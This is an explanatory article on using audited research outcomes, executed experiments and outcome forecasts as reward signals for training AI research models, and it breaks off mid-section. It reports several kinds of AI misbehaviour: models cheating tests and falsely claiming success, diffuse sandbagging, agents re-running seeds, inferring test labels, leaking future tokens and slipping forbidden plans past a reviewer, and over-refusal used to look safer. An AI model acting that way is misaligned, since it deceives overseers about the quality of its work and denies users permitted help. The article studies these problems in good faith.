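# Turning audited research outcomes into a training signal for AI models

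## Why research is hard to score for training

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. AI developers use this method widely on mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the scoring. They would like to use it on research too, training models to propose hypotheses, run experiments and report what they found.

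Training a model to do research requires a numerical score for how good each piece of research was, and the trustworthy ways of getting one are slow and expensive. The most careful is an audit, which means running the experiment in full or having an expert examine the work closely. The usual alternative is a proxy, a cheaper measure that people hope correlates with quality.

### Learning from a score

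A common form of the method is group-relative training, which *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper by Shao and colleagues. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the scorer marks each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score. The difference is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = score − group mean

Suppose four attempts at one task score as follows, with a mean of 0.60.

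| Attempt | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | +0.11 |
| 4 | 0.52 | −0.08 |

Training makes the policy more likely to produce attempts like attempt 3 and less likely to produce attempts like attempt 4, and it barely changes the likelihood of attempts like attempt 1. The advantage depends on how a score compares with the rest of its group, so a score of 0.55 would have had a positive advantage in a lower-scoring group. Older algorithms train a second model, called a critic, to estimate the expected score. Using the group mean instead saves computation and, according to *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*, makes training more stable.

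If all four attempts (rollouts) get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, "however many of those rollouts were wrong", as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts it. A test that every attempt passes is as useless for training as one that every attempt fails. The paper's version of the algorithm also divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. In the table the spread is about 0.07, so attempt 3 gets an advantage of about +1.5. Four scores ten times closer together would give exactly the same advantages. This helps when the small differences are real, but the algorithm reinforces differences that come from chance just as strongly.

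### From a mathematics answer to a research result

With the answer key, a program can check the final answer to a competition problem in about a second. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that this is why such problems work so well for training. His "law" is that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train a model on it. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. His evidence is that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to check. That is partly a selection effect because, as he notes, a benchmark without most of these properties would be unlikely to become popular. But his explanation, that a learner improves fastest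 when it can take many steps with a lot of signal in each, is sound enough.

Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population. He also points out that work done in advance can make checking easier. For example, one person can write an answer key or a good set of software tests that everybody then uses. However, nobody has an answer key for an open research question.

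In a hypothetical example, a policy has to find out whether a training method makes image classifiers more robust. A classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, and a robust one still names it correctly when the picture is blurred, darkened or otherwise altered. The policy writes the code, trains one classifier with the method and one without it, compares the two on altered pictures and writes up a conclusion.

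The first signal, available within minutes, is whether the code runs. A successful run rules out crashes but little else. The code may not implement the method it is supposed to test, or it may print a table of results without having trained anything.

After a few days, each classifier has a validation score, which is its accuracy on altered pictures kept out of its training. If the method gives 61% and ordinary training gives 55%, the six-point difference may not be due to the method, because the policy may have trained that classifier for longer or tuned it more carefully. The difference also may not hold for alterations that the validation set lacks. And if the policy tried thirty variants and reported the best, some of the difference is luck.

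An expert audit takes about 40 hours of work and comes back after several weeks. The expert reads the code, repeats the comparison from several random starting points, gives the ordinary classifier the same training time and adds new kinds of alteration. She concludes that four of the six points came from the longer training, and that the other two remain for blur but disappear for changes in lighting. Her verdict is the audited outcome, which is probably the best label anyone can get while it is still useful. But she has blind spots, and she cannot tell whether the two points would remain on much larger models or whether the idea will matter for work nobody has started yet.

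In some ways, the real test of research is whether other groups can replicate the study and whether engineers adopt the method, but this can take years to find out. Adoption is also an imperfect measure of quality. Engineers sometimes adopt methods because they are easy to install or come from a famous laboratory, and a careful study showing that a method does *not* work may save many people time without adding anything to their software.

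### Cost, delay, noise, disagreement and gaming

Five separate difficulties are tangled together in this example, and a remedy for one often leaves the others where they were.

The most obvious difficulty is the time auditing takes. At 40 hours per attempt, auditing a single group of four attempts takes 160 hours, about a month of an expert's working time, and gives the training algorithm four numbers. A training run goes through many groups, though how many need an audit depends on what else can supply the reward.

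Delay is a separate problem, because some slow signals take little work to collect. Citations are easy to count, but they take years to accumulate. Delay also makes a signal less useful for training. Group-relative training compares how likely the current policy is to produce an attempt with how likely the policy that produced it was, and it limits how much it learns from the attempt once those probabilities have diverged. It therefore needs fairly recent attempts. By the time the field has reached a judgment on the robustness study, the policy that wrote it is long out of use, and its successors make different mistakes.

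Noise is error in the reward that averages out over many samples. For example, retraining the classifiers from a different random start might give a gain of four points, or eight. Noise makes training slower and more expensive but doesn't change where it is heading. Bias is error that does not average out, so it pushes training in the wrong direction. (In statistical terms, noise is the variance of the error and bias is its mean.) If the validation set in the example holds mostly blurred pictures, every method that helps with blur will score too high, and collecting ten thousand more scores from the same set won't correct this.

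Group-relative training removes one kind of bias. If a grader scores every attempt at a task 0.1 too high, the mean also rises by 0.1 and the advantages don't change. Bias does damage when it varies with something the policy can change, such as how much of its effort goes into blur or how confident the write-up sounds.

Averaging experts' marks does not resolve a disagreement about standards, even though the disagreement can look like noise. Two experts may accept every fact in the audit and still differ on whether a two-point gain against blur is worth having. Their average mark is a compromise that possibly neither would defend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, success can be verified and experts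 reliably agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, because people recognise a good answer when they see one. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and they think research has many of them. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, without evidence for it. A panel of them marking research proposals would have agreed closely and been wrong, because their marks would have had little noise but a shared bias.

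Gaming occurs when training raises a score by exploiting the gap between the measure and what it is meant to measure. Wei's remark that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized" holds for flawed measures too. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive. If some attempts score well because they exploit a weakness in the scoring, they have positive advantages, and training makes similar attempts more common. The score and the true quality may well rise together early in training, but later the score can keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

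Human review can be gamed as much as automatic tests can. Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be concentrated where review is weakest. They also collect figures from developers' own reports. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, so these rates are weak evidence of how models behave on ordinary ones. But research questions regularly have no positive answer, and rewarding positive results then puts a model in a rather similar position.

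The five difficulties overlap with Wei's list, but that list leaves out gaming. A check can correlate closely with quality on the attempts a policy makes today, but stop correlating after the policy has trained on that check for a month. How good a reward is therefore depends on how hard one trains on it.

### Small shortfalls in safety research

These problems apply to research in general, but they matter particularly for AI safety research, because AI developers intend to hand much of it over to AI systems. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (Joshua Clymer, 2025) describes automating safety research as the main plan of many AI companies, and summarises the standard objection as "garbage-in, garbage-out": people want AI's help with this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so a model they train on their own judgements will reproduce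 their mistakes.

AI systems already do some of this work where a measure exists. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known ways models misbehave and compares automated researchers with 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the failure in question. The paper's stated limits are that all ten failures can be measured with public benchmarks or automated tools, that those measures are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

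In that open-ended part, a model may do worse work than it could through many small shortfalls, none decisive, such as a bug in one experiment or a much longer run than necessary in another. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a deliberate version of this, which it calls diffuse sandbagging. Each instance can look like an innocent error, and together they do significant harm only if they are very frequent. Anthropic thought the model probably had no such tendency. On projects that were an employee's main priority, it expected selective poor work neither to overturn the conclusions nor to more than quadruple the time needed to implement a given experiment correctly. A fourfold delay would still be a serious loss for researchers trying to keep pace with the systems they study. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post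 on Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, shows the same concern still first on a list that has grown to eight. Anthropic regards it as hard to detect and unlikely to lead to catastrophe by itself.

These shortfalls can be unintentional. A model that was never rewarded for making fair comparisons will skip them out of habit. Whether or not a shortfall is deliberate, training can counter it only if better work gets a higher reward. Anthropic says that reinforcement learning on checkable coding and machine-learning tasks creates pressure against such shortfalls, and that this pressure probably transfers "somewhat" to experimental safety research. It considers this a weak safeguard and says it was not training directly on safety-specific tasks at the time.

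### Christiano's low-stakes argument

There is reason to think that a good enough reward would help a great deal here. Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, considers situations in which people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and only its average behaviour over long periods matters. He argues that developers then don't have to foresee every tricky case, because they can train the system on the decisions that actually come up. When circumstances change, the system does badly until the developers collect new data and retrain it. Since each decision matters little, these periods do little harm in total. The main remaining problem is finding a good training objective, which in reinforcement learning means a good reward.

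Christiano also states the goal formally. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up with them, and T the total number of decisions. Over the whole period the system should fall short of an aligned one (one that does what people want of it) by an amount on the order of

ρ × k × √T

The total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision shrinks. With T = 10,000 and k = 1, and leaving constant factors aside, the total loss is 100ρ, equivalent to a hundred decisions going as badly as possible. With k = 100 it is 10,000ρ, equivalent to all 10,000 decisions going as badly as possible, and the guarantee is uninformative until T grows well beyond k². Delayed audits can make k this large in research. A research assistant that completes a hundred experiments in the weeks before the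 first audit comes back has a k of about a hundred.

The argument assumes that average performance is what matters, that retraining is faster than the accumulation of damage, and that the AI systems in use cannot seize resources or corrupt the training process before it can respond. It also assumes that the objective is good and can be learned by ordinary training. The √T guarantee does not establish this learnability for neural networks, because it holds for a simple class of problems (those with convex losses) that excludes them. Christiano expects, on heuristic grounds, that something similar holds for them. He also concedes that nobody can compute the true value of a decision when it depends on facts that give no feedback for years, and he settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation.

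Christiano does not regard even the low-stakes setting as safe. Where people cannot understand what the systems are doing, things can go wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Many small shortfalls in research fit this description fairly well. Retraining does not help if the reward doesn't penalize the problems people miss, because training longer on a biased reward makes the policy fit the bias better. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) keeps Christiano's division of the problem. It aims first at low-stakes alignment and at preventing a misspecified reward, and treats the high-stakes case as an extension.

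Researchers can dispute how much safety research is low-stakes in this sense. A single robustness experiment surely is, because an error wastes only a few weeks of someone's work and the audit can feed into the next round of training. Bowkis and colleagues consider a later step, in which a developer combines many results and concludes that the next model is safe to deploy. Ten papers may all rest on the same mistaken assumption, and a reader who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident. If the developer then deploys a misaligned model, the harm may come before anyone finds the error, so the developer can't rely on trial and error to correct it. Christiano's argument covers the experiments, provided that audits come back soon enough and reward the right things, but it doesn't cover the decision to deploy.

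## Scoring every attempt by running the experiment

The most direct way to reward research is to run every experiment the policy proposes and use the measured result as the score. This is sometimes practical in machine learning, because the experiment is a computer program and a small model trains in minutes. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way to propose ideas on two open-ended problems. Training improved the model's average idea but not its best ones.

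### From an idea to a number

The policy, the only part of the system that training changes, writes each idea in plain English. A separate system, the executor, scores the idea by running it as an experiment. Its *implementer* gives the idea and a working codebase to a language model, which drafts ten edits to the code in parallel. If an edit can't be applied to the codebase, the model gets the error log and can revise the edit up to twice. The implementer passes on the first edit that can be applied, whether or not it does what the idea described. A *scheduler* then assigns the edited code to graphics processors (GPUs) as they become free, and a *worker* runs the experiment and uploads the result.

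One of the two tasks is to improve the pre-training of a small language model with 124 million parameters. It comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach a fixed validation loss in the shortest time on eight GPUs. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. Contest runs vary greatly in length, so Si and colleagues gave every run 25 minutes and set the reward to 1/loss. The code they started from reaches a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of about 0.307.

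The other task is to improve group-relative training itself, used here to teach mathematics to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward is the small model's highest accuracy on validation problems at any point in a fixed-length run. The starting code reaches 48.0%. On both tasks, a failed run scores zero.

Si and colleagues used large groups to keep training stable. Each batch on the mathematics task ran 256 ideas on 256 GPUs. Each batch on the pre-training task ran 128 ideas on eight GPUs each, for a total of 1,024 GPUs and up to 430 GPU-hours. The 68 rounds of training on that task therefore took about 8,700 experiments and at most about 29,000 GPU-hours. That is a lot of compute, but an expert could not do the same job, because at the 40 hours per audit assumed earlier, a single batch of 256 ideas would take over 10,000 hours.

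The executor works well enough to supply a reward, but its success rate, and therefore an idea's reward, depends partly on which model writes the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully ran 84% of its own ideas on the mathematics task and 90% on the pre-training task. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas, the rates were 42% and 78%.

### A better average and the same best

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, with a standard group-relative algorithm. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the mathematics task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the pre-training task. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear trend. They consider the best reward more important than the average, because one idea that clearly beats the baseline is worth more to science than many safe ideas with a good average.

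They found the explanation by reading the ideas. The policy had converged on two simple changes for the pre-training task. One replaces RMSNorm, a standard method of rescaling the network's internal signals, with another method, LayerNorm. The other averages the model's weights over several points in training. These two ideas made up 51 of the 128 samples at the start and 119 at the end. The policy also reasoned for less and less time before proposing an idea. In the first 20 rounds, the ideas that followed the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those that followed the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning produces more complex ideas, which the executor more often fails to implement.

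The zero for a failed run makes this very costly for complex ideas. Suppose that in a batch with the initial average of 0.194, 63% of the ideas run and match the baseline, and the rest fail. Dividing by the spread of the scores, as in the version of the algorithm described earlier, gives these advantages:

| Outcome on the pre-training task | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 0 | −1.31 |
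| Run matches the baseline (loss 3.255) | 0.307 | +0.76 |
| Run matches the study's best idea (loss 3.141) | 0.318 | +0.84 |

Training rewards an idea that matches the baseline almost as strongly as the best idea in the study, and it mostly teaches the model to avoid failed runs. A simple idea that matches the baseline and runs 95% of the time earns 0.292 on average. An idea as good as the study's best would have to run 92% of the time to earn as much. On the mathematics task, where the scores are further apart, it would have to run 66% of the time.

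By the same arithmetic, the average could have risen from 0.194 to 0.246 just because the completion rate rose from 63% to 80%, even if every completed run had only matched the baseline. Some of the gain may instead have come from dropping ideas that ran but made the small model worse. Either change would make the policy more reliable without requiring it to discover a method that beats the baseline.

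### Executor or objective?

One remedy would be a better executor. The one in this study only asks a language model for an edit, without giving it tools or letting it install software, and Si and colleagues list promising ideas that it could not run. Another remedy would be a different training objective. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses this choice as a test question for language models. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the different objective, citing the high overall success rate as evidence that execution was solved. GPT-OSS 120B cited the lower rate on complex ideas and chose the better executor, which matches the answer the test attributes to the researchers.

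A better executor would remove much of the penalty on complex ideas, but training would probably still favour safe ideas over risky ones. Suppose every idea runs, and one kind always gives 50% accuracy while another gives 70% one time in ten and 45% otherwise. The risky kind averages 47.5%, so training favours the safe kind. But a researcher who can try ten ideas and keep the best should prefer the risky kind, which has about a 65% chance of reaching 70% at least once.

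Evidence from recommender systems also points to the objective. *REI* (2026) trained models to propose improvements to these systems and found that reinforcement learning concentrated their ideas on a few families of methods that the initial policy already preferred. The paper suggests this happens because some methods bring gains earlier than others. Changing the formula that a recommender is trained on can improve the measured score quickly, whereas representing each user as having several separate interests may bring less at first and more after further work.

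*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, likewise holds that maximizing expected reward inherently favours collapse. It describes alternatives from work on reasoning tasks, such as training a model to match a whole distribution of rewards or giving it a bonus for answers it has rarely produced. Si and colleagues tried three simpler remedies on the mathematics task. Showing ideas from the previous round to the policy brought no significant improvement. A bonus for longer output stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but the reward did not rise. A penalty for repeating the previous round's wording kept the ideas varied, and the reward rose about as much as it had without the penalty. They stopped these runs early, so the results are only weak evidence against such remedies.

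### Searching with the same score

Si and colleagues also used the executor's scores to guide an evolutionary search, which doesn't train the model that proposes ideas. The model proposes a batch of ideas and the executor scores them. In the next round, half the proposals are variants of ideas that beat the baseline, and the other half must differ from a random sample of earlier ideas. Later rounds contain more variants and fewer new ideas. A failed run wastes a place in the batch but does little other harm, because only ideas that beat the baseline get variants and the best idea stays on record.

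| | Mathematics accuracy | Time to the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 min |
| Search | 69.4% | 19.7 min |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 min |

The search needed about 500 ideas per model on the mathematics task and 800 on the pre-training task, against roughly 10,000 and 8,700 for reinforcement learning. The comparison is uneven because the winning searches used Claude models, while the reinforcement learning used the much weaker Qwen3-30B. In a cleaner test that used only GPT-5, the search clearly beat taking the best of an equal number of independent ideas. Search results kept improving over the rounds with Claude Opus 4.5 but levelled off early with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

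The human score of 68.8% came from the best student on a Stanford course that set the same problem as an assignment. The search beat it by only 0.6 points, and the search's score was the highest of hundreds on one validation set, so luck probably accounts for part of the lead. On the pre-training task, the people competing in the public contest were more than nine times faster than the search.

A measured score can be far cheaper in other fields. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of search to problems in computer systems, such as how to spread work across machines. Most of their experiments ran in simulators and cost from a few dollars to several tens of dollars per problem. One search found a load-balancing method that ran five times faster than the best known alternative. They stress that the approach depends on a reliable check of each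 solution, and that it is hard to build a cheap and faithful simulator for complex systems.

### A measured result is still a proxy

An experiment can run and still give a misleading result. A language model's validation loss is informative only if the model predicts each word without seeing it. During early development, the models proposing ideas several times leaked future words by changing the attention mechanism, which determines what other parts of the text the network draws on. The loss could then fall without any improvement in prediction. Si and colleagues responded by fixing the evaluation settings and scoring each trained model on one new token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On the mathematics task, they put the evaluation code in a separate file that the executor could not read or change.

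These measures protect the score from tampering, but the score can still be misleading. Si and colleagues describe the executor's failures as noise in the reward. But if the executor fails more often on complex ideas, as their data suggest, its failures bias the policy towards simple ones.

The score also cannot distinguish a better method from better tuning, which the expert in the robustness example had to check by hand. About 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas on the mathematics task only changed existing settings, including the one behind the 69.4% result. Si and colleagues also did not test whether the winning ideas still help on larger models or other datasets. That is what matters to a developer who wants to improve a large model, and testing it would take far more than 25 minutes on eight GPUs.

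### Automated researchers on a safety problem

Some safety research has a measurable score too. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes language models to reduce measured failures such as sycophancy, which is agreeing with what a user believes instead of with the truth. Two later Anthropic studies gave teams of Claude agents, called automated alignment researchers, more freedom to invent methods. In both studies, the agents used the score to guide their search. They trained other models in their experiments, but the results were not used to train Claude itself. The studies therefore provide evidence about how reliable a score remains when capable researchers try to raise it, but not about how training on the score affects a model.

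Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), set the agents the problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

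If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on true labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap between them. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 0.23. Nine agents recovered 0.97 within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

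The agents could submit solutions as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set. Some tried many random seeds (the starting points for a training run) and kept the one that happened to score best, and some worked out a few test labels from changes in their score. On the mathematics and coding datasets, they also found shortcuts that needed neither the weak teacher nor the strong student, such as choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was often correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Some of the shortcuts also worked on test data meant to be unfamiliar, because it contained the same patterns.

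Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods from the chat dataset on the other two datasets. The best method worked on both mathematics and code, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also ran one test of a high-scoring method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat dataset, far more than the researchers' 0.23, but in the production test it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they didn't get a strong enough signal from the larger model, so this may not be a fundamental limit.

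The agents' ideas narrowed here as well, although nobody was training the agents, so narrowing is not unique to reinforcement learning. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon concentrated on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. Giving each agent a different starting direction prevented this and led to faster progress and a higher final score. A search keeps its best result even if later ideas narrow, but a policy that has collapsed onto two ideas must be retrained before it produces many others.

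### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the full study behind the comparison with 28 human researchers mentioned earlier. The study covers ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and applied it to a model of two to seven billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored the resulting model. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

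Three to five benchmarks measure each failure. On each benchmark, the evaluator computes how much of the distance from the untrained model to a perfect score the method has closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 60% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third gets an overall score of zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 40%. A method must therefore improve on every benchmark to score well. It also has to pass a check that the model has not become significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

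The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. One more benchmark per failure was hidden from them, and the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to pick one leading method per failure for further tests, so the stricter test of these methods is Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour and then grades it. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on Petri for almost every failure, so their gains were not limited to particular benchmarks. The methods also remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger.

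The comparison with people is less informative. The human researchers had up to eight hours per idea and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say that picking the best attempt biases the agents' figure upwards, and they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. In a fairer test, agents started from the human ideas in 30 runs and could revise them. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

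### When a higher score stopped helping

Chen and colleagues also tested scoring teams on a single benchmark. One team, scored on a benchmark for hidden instructions, closed 71% of the distance on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the team's best method closed 2% and −12%, so the model got worse on one of them. They repeated the test with three teams working on jailbreaks, which are disguised requests for harmful help. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but its winning method made almost no difference on average to the others. The main results seem to have generalized because the score covered several benchmarks at once.

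Even the combined score may stop being meaningful near the top of the ranking. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different places in the ranking. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Place in the ranking | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
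| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. On deception, the winning method was no safer than the median one. This pattern is consistent with the start of overoptimization, but four methods for each of two failures are too few to distinguish a plateau from slow improvement. Chen and colleagues present it as an open question.

The easiest way for a model to look safer is to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The main study's capability check does not measure this directly, but the jailbreak teams and two longer runs on larger models had a separate limit on refusals. In one of the longer runs, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on the combined measure, but the limit ruled it out because it refused too many requests. The best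 version within the limit scored 21.6.

The capability check was fairly loose. It used so few test questions that it would usually detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the check rules out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss.

A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as outright gaming. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewing model. Among the flagged attempts, only a lucky re-run ever reached the top three, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents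 were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might manipulate the evaluation itself.

In their most realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and just over 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training. The 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main study because the agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

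### From guiding a search to training a researcher

Scores like these could in principle train a research model. Wen and colleagues suggest using their agents' logs, including the failed attempts, as training data for future agents. The amount of compute would be manageable. Running a group of 128 methods for half an hour each takes 64 GPU-hours plus evaluation, about a seventh of what one batch used on the pre-training task.

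But a policy trained on Chen and colleagues' score would probably meet the same difficulty as Si and colleagues' policy. Their score gives zero to any method that leaves one benchmark unimproved or fails the capability check. On three of the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, every human idea scored zero. Group-relative training gets no signal from a group in which every attempt scores zero, and when only some do, it favours the methods that most reliably avoid a zero. In a search, such a harsh rule just filters out bad candidates, but in training it would also discourage ambitious methods that usually fall short on one benchmark.

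The price is also low because the failures show up in short tests of small models. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs. Each score would then cost far more, which makes it attractive to predict an experiment's result instead of running it.

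## Forecasting results from experiments already run

Research groups keep records of thousands of past experiments, and published papers report many more. An outcome predictor uses these results to estimate how a new experiment would turn out without running it. A prediction can cost less than a dollar when the experiment would cost over a hundred. The predictor's accuracy is easy to test on past experiments, but it may be lower during training, because the policy will propose experiments unlike the ones on record.

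### From a record to a label

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete archive. Each of its 2,653 records describes an environment (the starting model with its data, budget and evaluation), an intervention (the proposed change, stored as a code edit or a new setting) and a gain (the improvement over the unchanged starting point). For example, if a change lowers validation loss from 1.200 to 1.185, the gain is 0.015. The archive includes changes that made results worse, so a predictor can also learn what fails.

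Papers rarely describe an experiment this fully, and different papers use different settings. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) therefore paired ideas only if the same paper had tested both. They labeled the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one, however small its margins, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. A language model extracted the results from the papers and sometimes got them backwards, for example by treating a high loss as good. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

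Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used public leaderboards in language processing instead. They rescaled the scores on each leaderboard to run from 0 to 1 and labelled the higher-scoring idea in each of 11,488 pairs as the winner. They also graded each pair's difficulty by the gap between its scores. The method gives a separate label for each benchmark, but ideas on one leaderboard often come from different papers, so a winning idea may have scored higher because of a larger model or more careful tuning.

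The predictor must not have access to the answers, but a paper's results may already be in a language model's original training data. Wen and colleagues required every test pair to include an idea published after June 2024, when the training data of their base model, GPT-4.1, ends. They also gave the model a search tool that returned only related papers from before that date. Mule and colleagues kept the ideas in their test set out of their training set, but the two sets cover the same years, so their base model's original training data may include some of the test papers.

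### Predicting the better of two ideas

Both groups counted a prediction as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders of presentation. Guessing at random each time scores 25% under this rule. A model that always chose by an irrelevant feature, such as the alphabetical order of the titles, would score about 50%.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, which raised its accuracy on 1,585 newer ones from about 52% to 77%. Other leading models of the time did little better than 50% without this training, even with the same search tool. The same fine-tuning raised the much older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45% to 54%, so the data probably contains no very simple shortcut.

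The system was compared with 25 researchers in language processing, who were recruited for the purpose. Each of 45 test pairs went to five of them, and they spent about nine minutes on a pair.

| Predictor | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 | 64.4% |

The system clearly beat the majority vote, but it got only two more pairs right than the best experts. The comparison somewhat overstates the experts' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones by their scores on these same pairs. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be between about 50% and 78%. Both the system and the experts were making quick forecasts from short descriptions, and a 40-hour audit of finished work would presumably be far more accurate.

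Another test used unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half of them written by AI. Expert researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The forecasting system predicted 21 of 33 results correctly (63.6%). This is encouraging, but each prediction compared a new idea with an existing baseline, so always choosing the more common winner would also have scored above 50%.

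Mule and colleagues showed that a small model can learn the task too. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 20% to 77.1% after fine-tuning on the labels, while GPT-5 without such training reached 61.1%. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the fine-tuned model fell to 46%, about the same as GPT-5. This is weak evidence that the model can judge ideas outside the field it was trained on, because the irrelevant rule would score at least as high. Mule and colleagues treat the result as some generalization because random guessing scores 25%. The fine-tuned model did better on the test pairs of Wen and colleagues, scoring 63%.

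### Correct answers with empty reasoning

The fine-tuned model gives only an answer. Mule and colleagues also wanted an explanation, so they trained the model with group-relative reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The model could gain or lose another point depending on whether it marked off a section for reasoning and labelled its answer.

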